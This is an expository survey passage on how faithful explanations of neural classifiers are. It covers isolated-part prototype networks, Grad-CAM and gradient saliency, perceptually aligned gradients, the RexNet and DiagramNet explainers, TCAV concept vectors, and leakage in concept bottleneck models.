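
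A guarantee of this kind covers only vectors and similarities. If a head prototype partly responds to image compression, the proof is still valid, even though a user who interprets the prototype as "head" is mistaken.

### Scores that add up over isolated parts

Newer image classifiers often replace convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which makes the problem of the surroundings worse. Its attention layers let every patch draw on every other patch, so after a few layers the vector at the bird's head may contain information from anywhere. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much prototype and part-based classifiers depend on this. They ran each classifier again while letting every region in its explanation see only its own patches. Because a network may fail simply because such inputs are unfamiliar, they also retrained its last layers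 under the same restriction. Accuracy on the bird photographs was:

| Classifier | Ordinary | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy, so its regions contain nearly enough information to identify the birds. The other three did not, which suggests that their predictions depend on evidence outside the regions they display. A test on the pixels gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced a region with its average colour, the transformer version of ProtoPNet still assigned the region 84% as much evidence as before.

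Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, prevents this by design. It crops the photograph to the bird and divides the bird into six parts, which it learns to find without human labels. The transformer then processes each part by itself. Since isolation also removes useful information about how parts go together, the network processes each of the 15 possible pairs of parts separately as well. For each class it has one learned prototype per part and one per pair. A part adds

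s × w × (cos(f, P) − 1)

to the score of a class, where f is the part's representation, P the class's prototype for that part, w the share of the bird that the part covers, and s a scale learned in training. A perfect match adds 0, and anything less subtracts. Suppose s is 20 and the head covers 30% of the bird. If the head's cosine similarity is 0.9 to the cardinal prototype and 0.5 to the blue jay prototype, it subtracts 0.6 from the cardinal's score and 3 from the blue jay's, and so favours the cardinal by 2.4. Pairs contribute in the same way, except that they all have equal weight. The class score is the exact sum of the part and pair terms.

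ProtoPNet's class score is also an exact sum, but with isolation, the representation in each term comes only from the pixels that the explanation credits. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore tested whether a part's stated contribution predicts the effect of removing that part from the photograph. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers they tested. When they replaced one part with the same part from a different species, the terms of the other parts hardly changed, and on the detailed classification tasks the new part favoured the species it came from in 57% to 80% of cases. The explanations also passed the model randomization test.

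Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points across three datasets, compared with the same network using full attention. The largest version reached 91.9% accuracy on the bird dataset. In a pilot study, 33 participants correctly predicted the network's decision 51.5% of the time with these explanations and 46.5% of the time with ProtoViT's, but the study was too small to support strong conclusions about such differences.

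The rest of the photograph still affects the result, because the network finds the parts using features computed from the whole image and because w changes if the other parts take up more or less of the bird. The prototypes are learned vectors, whereas ProtoPNet projects its prototypes onto training patches. The training photographs shown beside each part are the closest examples, and the network does not use them to classify the bird.

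Isolating a part also doesn't reveal which of its properties the network uses. If someone trained this classifier on Hoffmann and colleagues' mixture of compressed and uncompressed photographs, each head, wing and tail isolated from a compressed photograph would still contain traces of compression. Running the classifier on an uncompressed copy of the photograph would show whether it relied on those traces.

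## Saliency maps and sensory cues modelled on human perception

A saliency map colours every pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the output, whereas a prototype explanation draws boxes around parts of the image. People find a saliency map convincing when the coloured region has the shape of the object, because the network seems to use the same part of the image that they would. Some researchers have gone further and built networks that explain their outputs using cues, which are perceptible properties, such as loudness and pitch, that people use to recognise a category. In both cases, the resemblance to human perception makes an explanation plausible, but it isn't obvious that the resemblance is evidence of how the model works.

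### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

In ordinary networks, the simplest saliency map, the gradient of the class score, often looks like static with a faint outline of the object. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and co-authors introduced in 2017, marks whole regions instead. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a set of grids of numbers, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the photograph. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in a grid and averages these gradients to get the grid's weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the photograph.

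Suppose one grid has the value 3 at a bird's head and 0 at the feeder, with a weight of 0.5. Another has 1 at the head and 4 at the feeder, with a weight of −0.2. The head gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The feeder gets −0.8, which becomes 0, so the map leaves it blank even though it lowered the score. The averaging can also give credit to the wrong place. If the first pattern were equally strong at the head and the feeder, but the later layers used it only at the head, Grad-CAM would still mark both.

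### Changing the map without changing the predictions

Both methods often start from the class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The conversion is called softmax:

p_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …]

where f_i is the score of class i. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because exp(g(x)) cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The gradient of each score, however, changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

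For example, let r be the redness of the bird and c the brightness of one corner of the photograph. A network gives "cardinal" a score of 2r and each of the other two birds a score of 0. When r is 1, the probability of "cardinal" is 0.79, and the gradient of the cardinal score is 2 for r and 0 for c. A second network adds 5c to all three scores. It gives the same probabilities for every photograph, but its gradient is 2 for r and 5 for c, so its saliency map marks the corner as most important. Training does not favour either network, because the loss depends only on the probabilities.

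*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that after a small alteration to the image classifier VGG19, Grad-CAM maps computed from the pre-softmax scores consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while maps computed from the softmax probabilities did not change.

One remedy is therefore to use the probabilities, and another is to use the difference between two classes' scores, since g cancels in both. In the example, the gradient of the cardinal score minus the blue jay score is 2 for r and 0 for c in both networks. These remedies also suit the question most people have, which is why the network chose "cardinal" over another bird. The gradient of the cardinal score accurately describes that score, but the score alone does not determine the choice.

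Srinivas and Fleuret add that the gradient of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities, can also mislead. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. The new slope correctly describes the effect of input changes too small to see, but is useless for larger ones. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the loss is also close to zero, so random effects of training can easily dominate it.

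### Why gradients have any visible structure

If training constrains the gradients of the scores so little, it is puzzling that they show objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that a classifier is also, unintentionally, a model of what its images look like. One can read the score for "cardinal" as the logarithm of how probable a picture is among pictures of cardinals, plus a constant. The gradient of that score then points towards pictures that are more typical of cardinals. The gradient will look like a cardinal to the extent that this hidden model matches real photographs.

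They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks to match real images more closely or less closely. Score matching is a training method that improves the match, and anti-score-matching worsens it. A further network had a penalty on large gradients. To see what each network had learned about the classes, they started from random inputs and followed the gradient to raise the score of one class. A separately trained classifier then tried to name the class:

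| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |

The saliency maps followed a similar pattern. They looked most like the objects after score matching or the gradient penalty, and noisiest after anti-score-matching, although the ordinary network was the most accurate of the four. This supports the hypothesis, but it weakens the case for reading the maps as explanations, because a map's clarity depends partly on something other than how well the network tells classes apart.

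Srinivas and Fleuret also ran a deletion test in which they replaced the least relevant pixels with the image's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. On the ordinary network, gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks did better than the network's own gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret count this as a gain in explanatory power. But a map from one network shows what another computed only where the two happen to agree. Any map that separates the object from its background would probably do well on this test. The test also makes large changes to the image, while a gradient describes only the effect of very small ones.

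### Why robust networks outline objects

In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors reported that training networks to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs makes their gradients look much more like the objects people see. Other researchers found the same with other kinds of robust training, and now call such gradients perceptually aligned. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023).

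Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real photographs occupy only a thin region of the possible combinations, called the data manifold. A change can move a photograph along the manifold, for instance by making a bird slightly redder, or off it, by adding static. Srinivas and colleagues call a network off-manifold robust if it responds much less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it.

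An example with two pixels shows how this affects the gradient. Suppose the pixels x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real photograph. Network A returns x₁ and network B returns (x₁ + x₂)/2, so they agree on all real photographs. The gradient of A is (1, 0), which is the sum of (½, ½), a change along the manifold, and (½, −½), a change off it. These parts are equally long, so half of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold. The gradient of B is (½, ½), which lies entirely along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the network's response that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. For such noise, a network is therefore robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

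Robust training favours B. A and B are equally accurate, but a common version of robust training penalises the squared length of the gradient, which is 1 for A and ½ for B. In general, reducing a network's response along the manifold lowers accuracy, because that response separates the classes, but reducing its response off the manifold does not. This may also explain why the gradient penalty did so well in Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment, which they had left as an open question. The argument is rigorous for linear models, but Srinivas and colleagues describe their support for it in neural networks as empirical.

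Their experiments with CIFAR-10 networks fit the argument. Without robust training, the networks responded more to random changes off the manifold than along it. As the researchers increased the penalty, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like objects at an intermediate level of robustness, where the networks were still accurate. The researchers measured this resemblance by comparing each gradient with the output of an image-generating model, rather than by asking people. They used a similarity measure based on a neural network, which earlier work had found to match human perception well.

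They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, lie within the parts of the image that carry information about the label, which they call the signal. In images of cats and dogs against varied backgrounds, for example, the signal is the animal. In a related experiment, they added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, and the letter gave no information about the digit. An ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in a robust network.

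The definition of the signal is statistical, though. If most cardinals in the data sit at feeders, the feeder is part of the signal because it carries information about the label, so even the ideal classifier's gradient could highlight it. With many varied classes, nearly everything in the image may be informative. Srinivas and colleagues note that the gradient then cannot be expected to pick out a few interpretable features.

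### What a clean map is evidence of

Networks A and B both have faithful gradients. A's gradient marks only one pixel because A uses only that pixel, even though both pixels belong to the object. A noisy map can therefore accurately describe a network that is sensitive to noise, and replacing A's map with B's would make the explanation of A more plausible but less faithful.

If the map is the plain gradient of the probability, a clean outline shows that the network's output responds more to changes in the outlined object than to static elsewhere. The outline does not show whether the network uses the bird's colour or its crest, or what would happen if either changed a lot.

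Other maps support even weaker conclusions about the model. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a photograph, and its maps tend to look sharper. This average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's average output over noisy copies. Srinivas and colleagues list this as another case of robust models having clearer gradients. The original network may lack the robustness that makes the map clear. Guided backpropagation maps are weaker evidence still, since they can be sharp even for networks with random weights.

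Saliency maps can also be judged by whether they stay the same when the photograph changes imperceptibly. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes prediction robustness, where the label stays the same under small changes, from attribution robustness, where the map does, and notes that some training methods for prediction robustness also produce attribution robustness. A stable map is more useful to an auditor, but stability does not make it faithful either, since a map that marked the centre of every photograph would also be stable.

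### RexNet, an explainer modelled on listening

People cannot tell from a coloured region what about it mattered, and for sounds the colouring hardly helps, since few people can read a spectrogram. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, built RexNet, a network that recognises emotions in voices and explains its answers by following the stages of human perception. In the psychological theory they use, people select part of what reaches their senses, organise it into cues, and interpret the cues by comparing them with remembered or imagined examples.

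RexNet first turns a three-second clip into a spectrogram, an image of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. A convolutional network then makes an initial prediction by classifying this image into one of eight emotions. RexNet keeps the network's hidden representation of the clip for later.

The selection stage uses Grad-CAM, with a change that makes the map contrastive. To explain why a voice is angry and not happy, RexNet computes a map for each emotion and combines them:

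contrastive saliency = (1 − saliency for happy) × saliency for angry

Suppose one moment scores 0.9 for angry and 0.8 for happy, and another scores 0.6 and 0.1. Their contrastive scores are 0.18 and 0.54, so the second moment stands out. The user sees these scores as a coloured bar under the spoken words. Unlike subtraction, the contrastive formula keeps some credit for moments that matter to both emotions, but it does not cancel anything added equally to both scores.

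In the organisation stage, RexNet uses fixed formulas to measure six cues: shrillness (the share of energy above 500 hertz), loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and the proportion of pauses. Some measurements use only the moments that the saliency map highlights. Pitch range, for example, is the variation in pitch across those moments.

Interpretation requires a comparison, so RexNet generates a counterfactual voice for each of the other emotions. For example, a generator rewrites the clip to sound happy while keeping the words and the speaker. Its training rewards voices that the classifier labels as happy, that a second network cannot distinguish from real recordings, and that become the original clip again when the generator converts them back. RexNet measures the cues of the new voice and subtracts them from those of the original. A final classifier predicts the emotion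 from these differences and the hidden representations. A side module describes the differences in words, such as "lower loudness" or "similar speaking rate".

### Which parts of RexNet produce the answer

Only some of what RexNet shows its users helps determine the prediction. The final classifier uses the numerical cue differences, and the counterfactual voices and basic saliency map influence it through their effect on the cues. The classifier would give the same answer without the contrastive bar and the words describing the cues, which are only outputs.

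To train the side module, Zhang and Lim ran a statistical test on the whole collection of recordings to decide, for each cue and each pair of emotions, whether one emotion is typically higher, lower or similar. Every angry clip compared with a happy one therefore has the same target, so a module that recognised the two emotions could give the expected words without measuring any cue in the clip. RexNet's words agreed with these targets 71.9% of the time. This figure measures how well the words match average differences between emotions, not whether they describe the voice in a particular clip or the network's reasons.

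For the parts that do feed the final classifier, the question is how much it uses them. The table compares RexNet with the plain classifier, and with a version that uses real recordings of the same actor in place of synthetic voices:

| Measure | Plain classifier | RexNet, synthetic voices | RexNet, recorded voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the initial prediction | 75.7% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
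| Accuracy of the final prediction | – | 78.5% | 77.4% |
| Fall in accuracy without the salient parts | – | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| The same, with contrastive saliency | – | 13.7% | 16.3% |
| Counterfactual voice identified as the same actor | – | 60.2% | 96.2% |
| Counterfactual voice classified as the intended emotion | – | 30.7% | 75.7% |

RexNet's initial prediction, made before it uses any cues, is already more accurate than the plain classifier's, so the gain must come from training the modules together. Adding the cues then lowers accuracy by about a point. Zhang and Lim attribute this to the usual trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The final classifier may instead rely almost entirely on the hidden representations, which are enough for the initial prediction, and largely ignore the cues. Their experiments don't rule this out. An interchange intervention could test it by replacing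 one clip's cue differences with another's while keeping the hidden representations fixed. If the predicted emotion never changed, the cues would describe the clip without being a reason for the prediction.

The synthetic counterfactual voices are also unreliable. The classifier gave them the intended emotion only 30.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. RexNet therefore computes most of its cue differences between the clip and a voice that the classifier does not label with the intended emotion.

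Zhang and Lim tested the saliency maps by removing the salient parts, which lowered accuracy by about 15%. They conclude that those parts are "somewhat important". They give no figure for removing random parts of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the choice of parts.

The size of the dataset is also uncertain. Zhang and Lim report training on 7,356 audio clips of 24 actors from RAVDESS. But *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018), which introduced the collection, gives 7,356 as the total number of speech and song files in three formats, one of which is silent video. According to *Stacked convolutional neural network for emotion recognition using multi feature speech analysis*, only 1,440 of the files are audio recordings of speech. Zhang and Lim held out a fifth of their data for testing, so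 if they used the 1,440 files, the test set had 288 clips, and the one-point difference between the initial and final predictions amounts to about three clips. If they also took sound from the videos, copies of the same performance could have appeared in both the training and test data, which would inflate every accuracy in the table. All the actors speak the same two sentences, so the results may not carry over to ordinary speech.

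### What listeners gained from the explanations

Zhang and Lim judged the synthetic voices too poor to play to people, so both of their user studies instead used recordings of the same actor speaking the same words with a different emotion. They also chose only clips on which RexNet was right and its explanations were coherent.

In the first study, 14 people thought aloud while they labelled emotions. Before seeing any explanation, they listened for cues such as a flat or shrill voice, and some imagined what a neutral version would sound like. This reasonably supports the perceptual theory as an account of how people recognise emotion. They also relied on a rising or falling tone at the end of the sentence, which is not among RexNet's six cues. Many found the comparison recordings intuitive, while some found the cue descriptions too abstract. One thought the saliency bar showed changes in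 tone, which it doesn't. Another disagreed that the speaking rate was similar in a happy and a surprised clip. This listener may have misheard, but training the side module on average differences would also produce this kind of mismatch.

Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people online for the second study and excluded 14 who never played a clip. Each participant saw one of five displays: no explanation, the saliency bar, the comparison recordings, the recordings with cues, or all of these together. In the main trials, participants saw the explanation but not RexNet's prediction, and divided 100 points among the emotions according to how likely each seemed. Their score was the number of points they gave to the correct emotion.

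Only the recordings with cues gave a clear improvement over no explanation (p = 0.0007). The recordings alone gave a weaker one (p = 0.016), which missed the strict threshold of 0.005 that Zhang and Lim set because they made many comparisons. The saliency bar did not help, and neither did the full set, perhaps because it was too much to take in. Yet people rated the full set as more helpful than no explanation, so their ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation improved their answers.

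This is good evidence that comparisons and named cues help people recognise emotions, but it is little evidence that the explanations are faithful. A participant who hears the same actor sounding angry, sad and happy can match the clip by ear without learning anything about the network, and one participant described doing this. Zhang and Lim designed the task to test whether people could predict RexNet's answer. But RexNet was right on every clip they used, so predicting its answer was the same as recognising the emotion. A stronger test would include clips that RexNet gets wrong and measure how often the explanations lead people to its wrong answer. A faithful explanation should do so more often than one written without access to the model.

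### Drawing the shape of a heart murmur

A useful explanation for experts can follow the conventions of their field. *Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to heart murmurs, the abnormal sounds made by a faulty valve. Medical students learn to draw murmurs as shapes that show how loudness changes over time. Aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve, gives a diamond because the sound rises and then falls. Mitral regurgitation, a leaking valve, gives a flat band. In mitral valve prolapse, a click comes before the flat band. Mitral stenosis has a more complicated shape and, unlike the others, occurs in diastole, when the heart fills with blood.

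The network, DiagramNet, first finds the part of a one-second recording that contains the murmur and makes an initial diagnosis. It then fits each disease's shape, which is built from straight lines, as closely as possible to the loudness of the murmur. If the loudness at five moments is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the best flat band is at 1.8 and has an average squared error of 0.56. A diamond fits exactly, so its error is 0. One classifier uses these errors and the phase of the heartbeat to make a second diagnosis, and a final classifier combines the two diagnoses.

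The errors alone can't determine the diagnosis, because a complicated shape can imitate a simple one. The mitral stenosis shape has enough parts to copy the diamond exactly, so its error would also be 0 in this example. DiagramNet rules out mitral stenosis because the murmur occurs in systole, when the heart pumps, and mitral stenosis cannot cause a murmur in that phase. Lim and colleagues present this as part of the network's reasoning, and a doctor would reason the same way.

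However, DiagramNet sets the phase from its initial diagnosis, not from the sound. It chooses diastole if that diagnosis was mitral stenosis and systole otherwise. The explanation "This is not mitral stenosis, because the murmur is in systole" therefore reverses the order of the network's steps. The network treats the murmur as systolic because the initial classifier did not answer "mitral stenosis". Lim and colleagues claim that their approach reveals the true decision process, unlike explanations that only sound human. That is fair for the fitted shapes, which feed the second diagnosis, but not for the phase.

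DiagramNet was 96.8% accurate, compared with 86.0% for a plain network. The researchers cut 1,000 recordings, 200 for each of four diseases and 200 of healthy hearts, into 14,672 overlapping pieces. They put all the pieces of a recording in either the training set or the test set. DiagramNet's initial diagnosis was already better than that of every other model they tried, apparently because the network had also learned to locate the murmur. The diagnosis based on shapes was weaker and confused the three diseases whose murmurs occur in systole.

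The researchers' measures of "explanation faithfulness" compare DiagramNet's murmur locations and shapes with annotations they made by hand, a sample of which cardiologists checked. Good scores show that the drawing describes the heart sound accurately, which matters to a doctor, but not that the drawing determined the diagnosis.

In a small qualitative study, medical students preferred the murmur diagrams to saliency maps. This preference makes practical sense because a doctor can check a murmur diagram against the recording. If DiagramNet draws a mitral stenosis murmur during systole, between the first and second heart sounds, anyone trained to listen to hearts can see the diagnosis is wrong.

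## Concept bottlenecks and concept directions

Doctors can check DiagramNet's drawings because they use shapes that doctors already know. For photographs, the closest equivalent is an explanation in named visual features, such as "striped" or "red wing". It is difficult to connect these names to numbers inside the network. One method searches a trained network for the feature, and another trains the network to compute the feature as an intermediate step.

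### Finding the direction of a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which defines a concept by examples. To test whether a network's zebra score depends on stripes, the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the values they produce in one hidden layer. The concept vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

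Let a be the hidden layer's values for a photograph x, and let h(a) be the zebra score that the later layers compute from them. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

This is the slope of the zebra score for a very small move in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope:

TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

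Suppose the layer has two values and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for four zebra photographs are (1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.1), (−1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), the slopes are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.7. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A slope of 0.2 counts as much as a slope of 1, though Kim and colleagues note that another version could use the sizes of the slopes.

Even a random set of photographs produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, and discard concepts whose average score does not differ from 0.5 in a t-test. In one layer of GoogleNet, an image classifier, the "dotted" concept had a high score for zebras, but the test removed it. The test guards against unstable directions, but tiny effects can still pass. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the average over 500 runs is more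 than four standard errors above 0.5.

To compare TCAV with a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the correct captions replaced by random words. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on captions should do badly. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed these results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and for cucumbers, the image's score rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from two of the networks picked the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

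TCAV also gave a useful result for a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease, and the model often gave grade 2 to eyes that deserved grade 1. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance, but TCAV offers no way to do that.

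### Why a slope is weaker evidence than an intervention

A TCAV score of 1 for "striped" is evidence, but not proof, that removing the stripes would lower the zebra score. Suppose a hidden layer has one value for stripes and one for grass, and the later layers compute the zebra score from the grass value alone. If most of the striped examples show zebras on grassland, the concept vector will be roughly (0.7, 0.7). The slope of the zebra score along this vector is then about 0.7 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1, even though painting out the stripes would not change the zebra score. Repeating the test with new random photographs would not reveal the error as long as the striped examples stay the same.

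Concept vectors reflect such associations. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes. They suggest using such rankings to find biases in the example photographs.

Even with a clean direction, S has the usual limits of a gradient. It describes only the effect of a tiny step along v. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection also applies because h is a class score from before the softmax, so two networks with identical probabilities can have different values of S. A large step along v may also lead to hidden values that no photograph produces. Editing the input and running the network again avoids these problems if the edit changes only the concept. In the tests on rewritten restaurant reviews, TCAV never did as well as simply running the model on a similar real review.

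In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) raise a related objection to every method that looks for concepts after training. Even if some combination of neurons accurately predicts "the joint space is narrow", it is unclear how to change the neurons so that only this concept changes, so it is hard to test whether the concept affects the model's answer.

### Predicting the concepts first

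A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts that a model's predictions must pass through. The first part of the network, g, turns an input x into a predicted value for each concept. The second part, f, computes the class from those values alone. Engineers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept, but they need training examples labeled with both the class y and the concepts c.

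Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and separately teaches f to predict the class from the true concepts. In use, f receives the predicted ones.
- Sequential training teaches g in the same way, then teaches f to predict the class from g's outputs.
- Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise (loss on the class) + λ × (loss on the concepts).

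With λ near 0, joint training produces an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

They tried two tasks. In one, the network graded arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it identified the 200 bird species that researchers also use to test prototype networks, with 112 concepts such as wing colour:

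| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept layer, so the last figure comes from linear classifiers trained afterwards on its hidden layers. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the bird images, joint training recovered most of the accuracy that the other two methods lost.

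A bottleneck can also make a network less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network named the wrong species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck networks. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept appeared on many backgrounds during training.

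### Correcting a concept

Suppose a radiologist sees that the network predicted a bone spur where the X-ray contains only an artefact. She can set the value for "bone spur" to 0, and f will compute a new grade. Because she has intervened on a value that the network uses, the change in grade shows exactly how much the prediction depended on it.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained network did best, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction, because its second part had been trained on true concepts rather than predicted ones.

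Corrections can also fail. When the researchers gave the concepts too little weight in joint training, replacing predicted concept values with true ones slightly increased the error. Making f a single linear layer, which is easier to read than the three layers they normally used, also made corrections less effective, and they could not explain why.

For the birds, sequential and joint training pass f a score that can be any number, so it isn't obvious which score should stand for "yes". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Corrections worked better when f received probabilities instead, but this raised the joint network's error from 19.9% to 22.4%. The researchers call the bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

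Like other explanations of a model, a correction does not show what causes what in the world. In Koh and colleagues' example, correcting a wrong value for knee swelling can make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate because swelling accompanies arthritis, even if reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

### How colour can hide in "striped"

The bottleneck makes f depend only on the concept values, but each value can contain more than its name suggests. Suppose a network gives "striped" a value of 0.9 on red animals and 0.7 on blue ones, and all the animals are striped. Both values mean yes. The last layer can still tell the colours apart by computing

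score for the red species = 10 × (value − 0.8)

which is 1 for a red animal and −1 for a blue one. A user sees "striped: yes" beside both predictions and cannot tell why they differ. This is leakage, meaning information that passes through a concept bottleneck without belonging to the named concepts.

Leakage can also cause an accurate correction to produce a wrong prediction. If a user sees that the blue animal is striped and sets the value to 1, the score for the red species becomes 2 and the network gives the wrong answer. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 that the last layer uses to distinguish the colours.

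### Experiments that found leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained X-ray networks whose bottleneck contained only one of the ten concepts. A single concept should say fairly little about the arthritis grade. They compared each network with a model that received the true value of the same concept:

| Source of the grade | Typical error, range over the ten concepts |
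|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 |
| True value of the concept | 0.59–0.80 |

With joint training, one concept predicted the grade almost as well as all ten together, which gave an error of 0.42. Its value must therefore have contained information about the grade beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that only independent training may work as intended. They regard sequential training as similar to using the true concept, but its error was lower than the true concept's in nine of the ten cases and equal in the other, which may indicate mild leakage.

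Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird under both joint and independent training, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They concede that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this. The labels may also be a reason, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a network can learn to predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from its head. An explanation that cites the wing pattern as evidence for the species would then reverse the order of the network's steps, much as DiagramNet's statement about systole does.

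Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training leaks too, even though g is trained without the class labels. Their network predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help. The network was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

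This happens because a predicted probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between yes and no. One digit may look a little more like a 4 than another does, and the last layer can use the difference. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced meaningful concepts with arbitrary ones, by drawing random boundaries through the space of images and recording on which side each digit fell. The accuracy at telling odd from even was:

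| Number of random concepts | Using true yes-or-no values | Using predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Mahinpei and colleagues infer from the middle column that even yes-or-no concepts can encode more than intended. But that column arguably does not show leakage, because a hundred true facts about an image are informative in themselves. The gap between the columns is better evidence of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also warn that even if a predicted value for "increased tremors" is a good predictor of Parkinson's disease, tremors and the disease may not be strongly related in the data.

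The problem gets worse when a concept is left out. In a toy problem with three independent yes-or-no concepts, the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be sure of the answer when they agree but must guess when they differ, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck with those two concepts exceeded 90%, because its values for them also carried information about the missing one. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept did not help, since the slot didn't reliably learn it.

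Leakage also remained when the researchers tried concept whitening, which forces the representations of different concepts to be uncorrelated. Uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square but determines it.

### Measures and remedies

Leakage often raises accuracy, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the surplus over the best predictor that uses the true concepts:

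leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

By this measure, leakage was 19 percentage points in the digit network and more than 15 in the toy network. But the best accuracy is rarely known for real data, and the measure would be zero for a model that leaks but falls short of that accuracy.

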